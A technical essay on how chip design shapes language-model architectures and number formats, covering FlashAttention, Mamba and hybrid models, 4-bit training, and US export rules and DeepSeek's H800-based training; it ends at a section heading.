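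Researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Many of their methods reduced the arithmetic but saved little or no time, largely because they neglected memory traffic, according to Dao and colleagues. FlashAttention did more arithmetic than standard attention but finished sooner and produced the same result.

The ninefold reduction is larger than the gain in memory bandwidth from the H100 to Rubin, and it required no new chip. But it applies only when attention is computed for many tokens at once, as in training and prefill. Decode processes one query at a time, so the table of scores is a single row and most of the traffic comes from the key-value cache, which the chip still has to read.

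### Rewriting it for each new chip

Dao's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) divided the work among the A100's processing blocks more evenly and reached 230 trillion FLOP/s, 73% of the chip's peak. The same program reached 335 trillion on an H100, only about a third of that chip's peak, because it used none of the H100's new features.

FlashAttention-3, which Shah and colleagues wrote for the H100 in 2024, closed much of that gap. The H100 can fetch data and multiply matrices in the background while other units keep working. *Sim-FA* (2026) explains that FlashAttention-3 assigns some groups of threads only to fetching data and others to computing, and overlaps the softmax with matrix products on the tensor cores.

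NVIDIA's next chip, the B200, moved the bottleneck again. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) note in *FlashAttention-4* that each of its processing blocks has tensor cores twice as fast as the H100's, but the units that compute exponentials are no faster. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each 128 numbers long, the B200 needs 1,024 clock cycles for the matrix products and 1,024 for the exponentials. On an H100 the matrix products would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could finish while the matrix products were still running.

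FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials with ordinary multiply-and-add units. It splits $2^x$ into a whole-number power, which it writes directly into the number's exponent bits, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a short polynomial. The approximation error is smaller than the error from rounding to 16 bits afterwards. The program also skips the correction factor $e^{m-m'}$ unless it would rescale earlier results by a factor of more than 256. In the example above, the factor was about 7, so FlashAttention-4 would have kept the old maximum and got the same answer after the final division.

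With these and other changes, the program reaches up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of peak, and runs up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library. NVIDIA has doubled the rate of exponentials on the B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip, as *FLAMIA* (2026) also notes. This looks like an effort to speed up attention, though NVIDIA may have had other reasons. Faster arithmetic in small number formats makes the softmax bottleneck worse. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), which uses 4-bit numbers, again identifies the softmax as the bottleneck once the matrix products speed up.

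How fast attention runs on a chip therefore depends partly on whether someone has rewritten the program for that chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the tiling depends on the amount of on-chip memory, which varies between generations, and that chips older than the H100 can't use FlashAttention-3's 8-bit mode. The H100's matrix instructions don't run on the B200, so the program written for the H100 had to be changed. A buyer who switches to an unfamiliar chip, for legal or other reasons, has to adapt the program again or wait for someone else to do it.

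### What Mamba computes

FlashAttention leaves the transformer's mathematics unchanged, so the arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length and the cache still grows with every token. State-space models avoid both by keeping a running summary of fixed size. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, designed to match transformers at language. For each of the numbers in a token's vector, called channels, it keeps a state $h$ of $N$ numbers and updates it by

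$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^T h_t$$

$x_t$ is the channel's input at position $t$, and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ is a diagonal matrix, so it shrinks each number in the state by its own factor. $B_t$ determines what the model writes into the state, and $C_t$ determines what it reads out.

In earlier state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same at every position. A token's effect on a later output then depended only on the distance between them, so the chip could compute all outputs at once as a convolution. But such a model can't retain or discard tokens based on their content. Gu and Dao tested this with a task that requires copying certain tokens and ignoring the filler placed at random between them. The older models did poorly because they applied the same factors to relevant and irrelevant tokens. Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the amount of fading from the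 current token, which solves the task but rules out the convolution.

Mamba can still train in parallel because its update, unlike that of an LSTM, is linear. For one number in the state, with fading factors $a_1$ and $a_2$ and inputs $b_1$ and $b_2$, two updates combine into one of the same form:

$$h_2 = a_2(a_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

In a procedure called a scan, the chip can merge neighbouring pairs of updates, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 tokens. Because the states take up $N$ times as much space as the inputs, Gu and Dao borrowed FlashAttention's approach and kept the states in on-chip memory. Their version ran up to three times as fast on an A100 as earlier methods. Mamba also generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, because it has no cache to read.

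However, the scan barely uses the chip's matrix units. Each number in the state has its own fading factor, so the multiplications and additions are separate, and the chip has to do them on its much slower ordinary units.

### How Mamba-2 turned the scan into matrix products

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, removed this obstacle by restricting the model. In Mamba-2, all the numbers in a head's state fade by the same factor $a_t$ at each step. The output at position $i$ is then

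$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} (a_i a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1})\,(C_i \cdot B_j)\,x_j$$

With separate factors for each number in the state, the fading would be mixed into the product of $C_i$ and $B_j$. With a single factor it comes out in front, and the remaining terms $C_i \cdot B_j$ are the entries of an ordinary matrix product. For all positions together,

$$Y = (L \circ CB^T)X$$

where $L$ is a table of the accumulated fading factors and $\circ$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. This is attention without the softmax, with $C$ as the queries, $B$ as the keys and $X$ as the values.

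Using the attention-like form on a whole text would take as much computation as attention, so Dao and Gu split the text into chunks. Within each chunk, the chip uses this form to compute the outputs as if the chunk started with an empty state, and another matrix product gives the state at the chunk's end. A short scan then passes the states from chunk to chunk, and a final matrix product adds the effect of earlier chunks to each output. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens needs a scan over only 64 states, and nearly everything else runs on the matrix units.

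Dao and Gu report that Mamba-2's core algorithm is 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's scan and allows a state at least eight times as large with little slowdown. It becomes faster than FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and is six times as fast at 16,000. A complete Mamba-2 model may still train more slowly than a transformer on short texts, because half of a transformer's layers are plain layers of weights, which chips run very efficiently.

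They also trained several models of about 2.7 billion weights on the same 300 billion tokens:

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 6.22 | 59.9% |
| Transformer (improved recipe) | 6.13 | 60.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 6.09 | 60.2% |
| Mamba-2 with 6 attention layers out of 64 | 5.95 | 61.0% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. These results are less favorable to Mamba than Gu and Dao's earlier claim that it matched transformers twice its size. That comparison used Pythia, an older family of transformers, and Mamba's advantage disappears against a better-trained transformer. Mamba-2's restriction did not visibly hurt its performance here.

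*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Gu and Dao co-authored, says that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for faster training and performs worse than Mamba when both have the same inference budget. This is fairly direct evidence for a hardware lottery, since Mamba, the more general model, might have been the better choice on a chip without matrix units.

Mamba-2 was also designed for training, and in decode it leaves much of the chip idle because updating the state takes little arithmetic for each byte moved. Mamba-3 changes the update so that each step does a small matrix multiplication on the same state. This increases the arithmetic in decode by up to four times but takes about the same time, because memory was already the limit. With 1.5 billion weights, Mamba-3 scored 1.9 percentage points higher than Mamba-2 and 2.2 higher than a transformer. It is unclear whether that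 lead would hold in a much larger model.

### Hybrid models and sparse attention

A state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so models like Mamba are weak at tasks such as looking up a number in a phone book. One remedy is to keep a few attention layers, as in the last row of the table. In a smaller experiment with 48 layers, Dao and Gu found the lowest perplexity with six attention layers (8.26, compared with 8.60 with none and 8.68 for a standard transformer). They suggest that attention retrieves particular earlier tokens while the other layers do the general processing. The hybrid in the table has 6 attention layers where the transformer has 32, so with the same heads its key-value cache would be less than a fifth the size.

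Large developers have since adopted this design. Lahoti and colleagues cite hybrids from NVIDIA and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba that use Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Linear attention drops the softmax, so the model can add each key and value to a fixed-size state instead of storing them separately. Lahoti and colleagues say these hybrids match pure transformers and are much more efficient.

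Other models keep attention but read less of the cache. Dao and colleagues had already built a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of the table of scores. It was 2 to 4 times as fast as the full version, and its running time fell in proportion to the share of blocks skipped. Skipping blocks suits a chip that reads memory in contiguous stretches and multiplies in tiles, whereas skipping scattered entries can reduce arithmetic without saving much time.

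DeepSeek Sparse Attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, limits how much of the cache the chip reads at each decode step. Suppose a model with a cache like Llama 3 70B's has read 128,000 tokens. Reading the full 42.9 gigabytes takes a Rubin chip about 2.2 milliseconds per new token. If the model selects only 4,000 tokens, the chip reads 1.3 gigabytes in 0.07 milliseconds, plus the time needed to select them. But the full cache must stay in memory, because a later step may select different tokens. Sparse attention therefore reduces the need for memory bandwidth but not capacity, while replacing attention layers with state-space layers reduces both.

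*SketchSSM* (2026) measured decode in three recent models that mix linear and softmax attention:

| Model | How it limits the cost of its remaining attention layers |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 8-bit key-value cache |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next (Alibaba) | Its own sparse attention |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (Zhipu) | DeepSeek Sparse Attention and DeepSeek's compressed cache |

Ordinary attention now takes only a small part of the decode time in these models. At the largest batch size, the linear layers take 42–75% of decode time because each one keeps a separate state for every user, and the chip reads and updates all these states for each token. An earlier method, ReplaySSM, collects several updates before writing them to the state, which leaves reading as the main bottleneck. SketchSSM is designed to reduce the reading too, by using a smaller summary of the state.

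This evidence suggests that a rival to attention has to be expressible in operations the chip does well. Mamba was as good as a transformer of its size and generated text faster, but the layers that Lahoti and colleagues list in large hybrids train mostly through matrix products. Training this way isn't sufficient to replace attention entirely, since Mamba-2 did so and developers still kept some attention layers for their accuracy. The evidence also doesn't prove that matrix products were the deciding factor, because Mamba-2 had a larger state and came with other improvements.

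### Choosing a model from the chip's roofline

Designers usually settle on a model first and then make it run faster. In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the chip instead. Several of them work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and their chip is NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small module for cars and robots. It serves one user at a time, so it can't share each fetch of the model's weights across a batch of requests.

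Their method combines two formulas. One predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) from its shape:

$$\hat{L} = c_0 + \frac{c_1}{l^{p_1}} + \frac{c_2}{d_m^{p_2}} + \frac{1}{r^{p_3}}\left(\frac{c_3}{d^{p_4}} + \frac{c_4\,\rho^{p_5}}{d^{p_6}}\right)$$

where $l$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the token vectors, $r$ the relative width of the plain layers, $\rho$ the share of experts each token uses and $d_m$ the size of the keys in the cache. The team estimated the remaining constants by training 170 models on 10 billion tokens each. The other formula applies the roofline rule to every layer and adds up the resulting times for a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 16. It can evaluate more than 50,000 designs in about 20 minutes. The researchers then look for designs that no other design beats on both loss and speed.

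Every design on that frontier was a mixture of experts, and most had fewer than 20 layers but unusually long token vectors. The best number of experts depended on the stage. In decode, the chip fetches only the weights of the expert used for the current token, so extra experts add almost no time. In prefill, the 1,024 tokens are spread over all the experts. If each token uses one expert, each expert processes about 128 tokens when there are 8 experts but only about 16 when there are 64, so fetching weights becomes the limit on speed.

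Sun and colleagues chose a design that runs as fast on the Orin as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and trained both on the same data. Their design reached a perplexity of 50.88, 19% lower than the Qwen design's 63.14. This result compares architectures and doesn't show that their design beats the model Alibaba released, which was trained differently. The comparison also matches speed but not memory use. If the winning design is a mixture of experts, like every other design on the frontier, it probably needs to store more weights.

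The formula for loss explains 95% of the variation among models the team held out of the fitting, although the paper gives the number of those models as 32 in one place and 17 in another. The team trained on only 10 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Dao and Gu used for their larger models, and longer training could change which shapes perform best.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the best design for one chip or workload doesn't carry over to another. A rule that reduces a chip's memory bandwidth but not its capacity would therefore change which model is best for that chip. By the reasoning above, it would favour models with many experts, small caches and sparse attention. Developers would then lose less useful performance than a test with existing models suggests, but only if they trained new models for the chip.

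## Number formats from 32 bits down to 4

Storing each number in fewer bits, like adopting a new architecture, can get more out of a chip's memory bandwidth. It also speeds up the arithmetic.

### How a chip stores a number

Chips store numbers in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits (the exponent) give a power of two, and the rest (the mantissa) give the digits after the point:

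$$\text{value} = \pm\, 1.\text{mantissa} \times 2^{\text{exponent} - \text{offset}}$$

More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more mantissa bits allow finer steps between numbers. The 4-bit layout E2M1, for example, has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. It stores 6 as exponent 11 (binary for three) and mantissa 1. Subtracting the format's offset of 1 from the exponent gives 2, and a mantissa of 1 stands for 1.5, so the value is 1.5 × 2². The only non-negative numbers E2M1 can represent are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Formats this short therefore add a scale, a multiplier that a block of numbers shares.

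| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value before scaling | Shared scale | Bits per number, including block scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None | 32 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | None | 16 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None | 16 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | One per matrix or per block | 8 to 8.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | One per matrix or per block | 8 to 8.25 |
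| MXFP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | A power of two for every 32 numbers | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | An E4M3 number for every 16 numbers, and an FP32 number for the whole matrix | 4.5 |

MXFP4 is part of an open industry specification, and both NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X chips support it (*CertiSum*, 2026). NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own format.

Shorter numbers save time in two ways. First, the chip has fewer bytes to fetch. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on one Rubin chip, storing all the weights in NVFP4 would cut the minimum time for a 4,000-token answer from 29 seconds to about 8. Second, multipliers become smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. A simple multiplier needs one cell for each pair of mantissa digits, one from each number. Counting the leading 1, BF16 has 8 digits and needs 64 cells, while E2M1 has 2 digits and needs 4. The rest of the chip doesn't shrink as much,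 because the chip still adds up the products in higher precision. On Blackwell Ultra, peak speed is 2.5 PFLOP/s in BF16, 5 in 8-bit MXFP8 and 15 in NVFP4, according to *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, a November 2026 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

### Rounding a block to 4 bits

To convert a block to MXFP4, the chip finds the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the block's largest magnitude and divides it by 4 to get the scale. It then divides every number in the block by the scale and rounds each result to the nearest E2M1 value. The table shows this for a block of four numbers (a real one has 32), first with 0.7 as the largest and then with 0.7 replaced by an outlier of 12.

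| Number | With 0.7 in the block (scale 0.125) | With 12 in the block (scale 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 12 | 5.6 rounds to 6, giving 0.75 | 6 stays 6, giving 12 |
| −0.4 | −3.2 rounds to −3, giving −0.375 | −0.2 rounds to 0 |
| 0.26 | 2.08 rounds to 2, giving 0.25 | 0.13 rounds to 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 rounds to 1, giving 0.125 | 0.05 rounds to 0 |

One outlier wipes out the other three numbers. NVFP4 limits this by using blocks of 16 numbers, so an outlier affects at most 15 others.

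A power-of-two scale causes a second problem. If the largest number were 0.76, dividing by 0.125 would give 6.08, slightly above the maximum of 6. Rounding the scale up to 0.25 avoids this, but the largest result is then about 3, and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4's scale has three mantissa bits, so it can come within about 6% of the ideal. Power-of-two scales need simpler hardware, however. *Cruella* (2026) explains that applying one takes an addition to the exponent or a shift, whereas other scales need a multiplication.

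### Training in 16 bits

Gradients, the values used to adjust each weight during training, are often tiny. FP16 can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the model's loss by a large number, such as 32,768, before computing gradients. Every gradient grows by the same factor, so this one becomes about 0.0003. The program divides the gradients by that factor before it changes the weights. If a gradient becomes too large for FP16, the program skips that step and lowers the factor, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

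The other problem arises when the program adds an update to a weight. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to 1 changes nothing, even if repeated a thousand times. Developers therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, apply the updates to it, and make a fresh 16-bit copy for each step. In one experiment in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), which introduced these techniques, updating 16-bit weights directly reduced the network's accuracy by 80% relative to 32-bit training, while using a master copy matched the 32-bit accuracy.

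BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers the same range and doesn't need loss scaling. But its steps are eight times coarser than FP16's, so the master copy is still useful.

### Smaller blocks for 8 bits

FP8 has too little range for one scaling factor to serve the whole model. Developers first gave each matrix its own scale, but a single outlier could then affect the entire matrix. Later methods use smaller groups. The model DeepSeek-V3 has one scale for every 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. MXFP8 has one for every 32 numbers. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) points out that E4M3 covers a range of about 18 doublings, so losing up to one of them to a power-of-two scale matters little. The loss matters more for E2M1, which covers fewer than four.

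### Rotations and stochastic rounding for 4 bits

NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the 4-bit training method that most later work builds on. About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16, because training diverged when all of them used 4 bits. Attention also stays in higher precision, and the master weights are kept in FP32.

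To reduce the effect of outliers, the recipe rotates blocks of numbers before rounding. It uses a Hadamard matrix, which contains only 1s and −1s apart from a constant factor. For a block of four,

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (12, −0.4, 0.26, 0.1) into (5.98, 6.28, 5.62, 6.12). If the chip rotates both inputs of a matrix product, the rotations cancel, since $(Hx)\cdot(Hy) = x \cdot y$. Before rounding, the answer is therefore unchanged.

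In a block this small, the rotation doesn't preserve the small numbers. With a scale of 1, ordinary rounding would turn all four rotated numbers into 6, and undoing the rotation would give 12 and three zeros again. Larger rotations mix more numbers, and the results tend towards a bell curve, which a 4-bit format can represent more easily. NVIDIA found that 16 × 16 rotations worked better than 4 × 4 and about as well as 128 × 128. It rotates only the inputs to the calculation of weight gradients, because it measured no benefit from rotations elsewhere in small models.

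Stochastic rounding prevents small errors from all going in the same direction. In the outlier example, 0.26 became 0.13 after scaling, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding always gives 0. Stochastic rounding gives 0.5 with a probability of 26% and 0 otherwise. After rescaling, the average is exactly 0.26. Training averages gradients over many tokens, so random errors largely cancel, while a consistent bias would build up. The recipe uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, because in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, the randomness does more harm than good. Stochastic rounding can also make gradients too noisy, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that rotating them first reduces this noise.

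Researchers still disagree on the details of the recipe. NVIDIA found that randomly flipping signs within the rotation helped its larger models. But *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that when all three matrix products of a layer used MXFP4, training Llama 3.1 8B converged only with a fixed rotation, not with a randomised one or with stochastic rounding alone.

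### Experiments with 4-bit pretraining

Researchers usually measure how much 4-bit training degrades a model by the loss gap, the percentage by which the model's loss exceeds that of the same model trained in 8 or 16 bits. In its 2025 report, NVIDIA tested models with 12 and 8 billion weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applied the recipe to a far larger mixture of experts. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues improved the recipe, mainly by replacing stochastic rounding with a less noisy alternative.

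| Model and format | Weights | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report, NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1% for most of the run, slightly above 1.5% at the end |
| 2025 report, NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | About 1.5% |
| 2025 report, MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | About 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVFP4 | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | Short BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% on average |
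| Nemotron-H, improved NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, improved NVFP4 | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |

Closing a 1% gap in loss can take many more training tokens. In the 2025 report, MXFP4 and NVFP4 were only about one percentage point apart, but MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

Test scores, however, hardly changed. The 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 version. It did almost three points worse on coding, a gap NVIDIA suspects was noise. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes switching a copy of the model to MXFP8 late in training, which improved the loss but produced no lasting improvement in any test score. Either the loss gap overstates the damage or the tests are too coarse to detect it.

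The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is also less reliable than the others. NVIDIA took the 4-bit model at three points, continued in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. It didn't train a second copy in BF16 from the start, so the figure can't include any lasting harm from the earlier 4-bit training. Training also diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure to summing some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. It never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion tokens, and switching to BF16 didn't fix it. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate sooner and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

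Short tests can miss such failures. When every layer used 4 bits, the 8-billion-weight model in Agrusa and colleagues' experiments diverged only after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. They conclude that some layers must stay in higher precision, but this may not hold for every model. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers.

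The gain in speed is much smaller than the peak figures suggest. Dory's training ran about 20% faster than in BF16, and NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports up to about 1.6 times the throughput of BF16 for its low-precision recipes. Thinking Machines Lab used 4 bits only for the forward pass through the experts of its model Inkling 2 Small. Compared with training entirely in MXFP8, this sped up pretraining by 8% and reinforcement learning by 20%, as smaller weights make writing the attempts faster. The gain is limited because only some of the matrix products use 4 bits, and communication between chips takes up a larger share of the time once the arithmetic is faster. If closing a gap of one percentage point really takes a third more tokens, 4-bit pretraining could add more training time than it saves for a developer who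 cares about loss. Most of the evidence in its favour comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

### Models released in a chip's own format

The case is much stronger for running models, and developers now publish models in formats that particular chips can use directly. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra in both BF16 and a mixed version that stores most experts' weights in NVFP4 and other parts in 8 or 16 bits. The mixed version reduced the model from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has a trillion weights, also came in BF16 and NVFP4, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

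The loss of accuracy is usually small but varies by task. The BF16 and NVFP4 versions of one model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) both scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the BF16 version scored 24.4% and the NVFP4 version scored 22.1%.

A model's number format can make some chips less suitable for running it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its experts in 4 bits, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running it on older AMD chips that have no 4-bit matrix units. Unpacking the numbers and handling their scales became a significant part of the work. In August 2026, NVIDIA published its own NVFP4 version of a DeepSeek-V4-Flash model.

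Even a chip without 4-bit arithmetic benefits from 4-bit storage. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's H100 generation, which has no 4-bit units. They computed in FP8 but stored activations and sent them between chips in MXFP4, which saved memory and bandwidth without hurting convergence. Buyers who can't get the newest chips can use software like this to recover part of those chips' advantage.

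Models have also shaped chip design. From Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA raised peak 4-bit speed from 10 to 15 PFLOP/s but left the ratio between 8-bit and 16-bit speed unchanged. NVIDIA probably expected customers to run most of their models in 4 bits.

### DeepSeek's scale format for Chinese chips

DeepSeek chose a number format for chips that weren't yet on sale. When it released DeepSeek-V3.1 on 21 August 2025, it said the model used "UE8M0 FP8 Scale". UE8M0 numbers are unsigned, with eight exponent bits and no mantissa, so each one is a power of two. The model used this format for its scaling factors and ordinary 8-bit numbers for its weights. DeepSeek then added a comment, which Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* translates as "UE8M0 FP8 is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips."

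Shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 20% in one day, the most the exchange allows, and another 11% the next, according to Interconnected's *the real deepseek moment just arrived*. DeepSeek hadn't named Cambricon or any other chipmaker. Jiang reported in *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency* that analysts and industry insiders saw a new level of coordination between Chinese model developers and chipmakers.

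The format suits this purpose because a chip can apply power-of-two scales with simpler circuits. Training with these scales from the start also avoids rounding the weights again later. But the format doesn't tie the model to Chinese hardware. In its description of the model, DeepSeek says it chose the format for compatibility "with microscaling data formats", the open specification that Blackwell also supports. The comment is good evidence that DeepSeek had future Chinese chips in mind, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. Chipmakers may have told DeepSeek what they were building, or both may have followed the same standard.

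### Which operations should a rule count?

A 4-bit FLOP is less work for the hardware than a 16-bit FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips at peak speed would last about 4.6 days in BF16 and about 18.5 hours in NVFP4. A real 4-bit run mixes formats, so its operation count isn't enough to work out how much chip time it used unless the developer reports each format separately. *CertiSum* notes that even "MXFP4" doesn't fully define an operation, because the specification leaves the precision of the sums and the rounding method to the chipmaker.

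The US export rules multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers. For Blackwell Ultra, the result is 40 for both 16-bit (2.5 × 16) and 8-bit (5 × 8) arithmetic, but 60 for 4-bit (15 × 4).

Weighting operations by bit width would be a mistake in a rule that counts the total operations used to train a model. A 4-bit run produces nearly the same model as a 16-bit run with the same number of operations, but its weighted count would be only a quarter as high. Developers could then stay below a threshold by switching to a format with fewer bits.

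For chips, counting only 16-bit speed would create a different loophole, because a designer could make a chip that is slow in 16-bit arithmetic but very fast in 4-bit. In 2023 such a chip would have been little use for training large models. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 4-bit training on 20 trillion tokens suggests it could be useful now, though the chip would still need enough 16-bit arithmetic for attention and the last layers.

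## DeepSeek-V3, a model designed around an export-limited chip

DeepSeek chose the scale format of DeepSeek-V3.1 with future Chinese chips in mind. It had trained the original DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on a chip that NVIDIA made only because of a US export rule. DeepSeek's engineers later published a detailed account of how that chip's limits affected the model.

### The October 2022 rule and the H800

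The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, began to require a licence for sending a chip to China if the chip met both parts of a test:

- It can exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions and all inputs and outputs. Connections to volatile memory, which includes HBM, don't count.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, is 4,800 or more. A chip reaches this with 300 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

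If a chip handles several number formats, the rule uses the highest product of speed and bit length, excluding speeds that depend on skipping zeros. The Bureau would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial. It wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for its military, including its nuclear weapons programme, and for surveillance of its citizens.

NVIDIA's H100 met both conditions for needing a licence. Its 16-bit speed of about 988 trillion FLOP/s gives a product of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit, and its links run at 900 GB/s. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so NVIDIA could avoid the requirement by getting under either limit. Getting under the arithmetic limit would have meant giving up about 70% of the chip's speed, so NVIDIA slowed the links instead.

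It had already done this to the older A100. The resulting A800 had links of 400 GB/s instead of 600, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. In March 2023 NVIDIA confirmed that it had made an equivalent of the H100, called the H800, and that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. The company wouldn't say how the two chips differed, but an industry source told Reuters that the H800's links ran at about half the H100's rate (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban*, 2023).

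According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), NVIDIA cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 GB/s. It also reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which neural networks hardly use. NVIDIA probably went as low as 400 because the rule's 600 GB/s limit also had to cover the chip's connection to the rest of the server. It could leave the memory alone because the rule didn't cover memory bandwidth.

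### The model and the cluster

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 61 layers and represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers. In all but the first three layers, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts and to one more expert that processes every token.

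This reduces the amount of computation needed for training. Zhao and colleagues put it at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 405B, which use all their weights for every token. However, the design also increases traffic between chips.

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. NVLink joined the chips within a server, and InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, joined the servers. In each direction, NVLink provided 200 GB/s (about 160 in practice) and each chip's network card provided 50 GB/s (about 40 in practice). DeepSeek split the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers.

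### Training without tensor parallelism

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it requires chips to combine partial results in every layer, which is inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed.

By a rough estimate, tensor parallelism on H800s could have lengthened training by nearly half, unless the chips could keep computing during the transfers. In 16 bits, a token vector takes up 14,336 bytes. To add up eight partial versions of it, each of a server's eight chips has to send about 25,000 bytes, which takes 0.16 microseconds at 160 GB/s. A layer usually needs two such sums in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which comes to about 0.31 milliseconds of chip time per token over 61 layers and eight chips. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day, or one for every 0.65 milliseconds of chip time. With NVLink at the H100's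 speed, the transfers would take 0.14 milliseconds per token instead of 0.31.

DeepSeek didn't split individual matrices across chips, so it needed to save memory in other ways. It spread the experts over 64 chips, recalculated some intermediate results in the backward pass instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the weights in the servers' ordinary memory.

### Hiding the traffic with DualPipe

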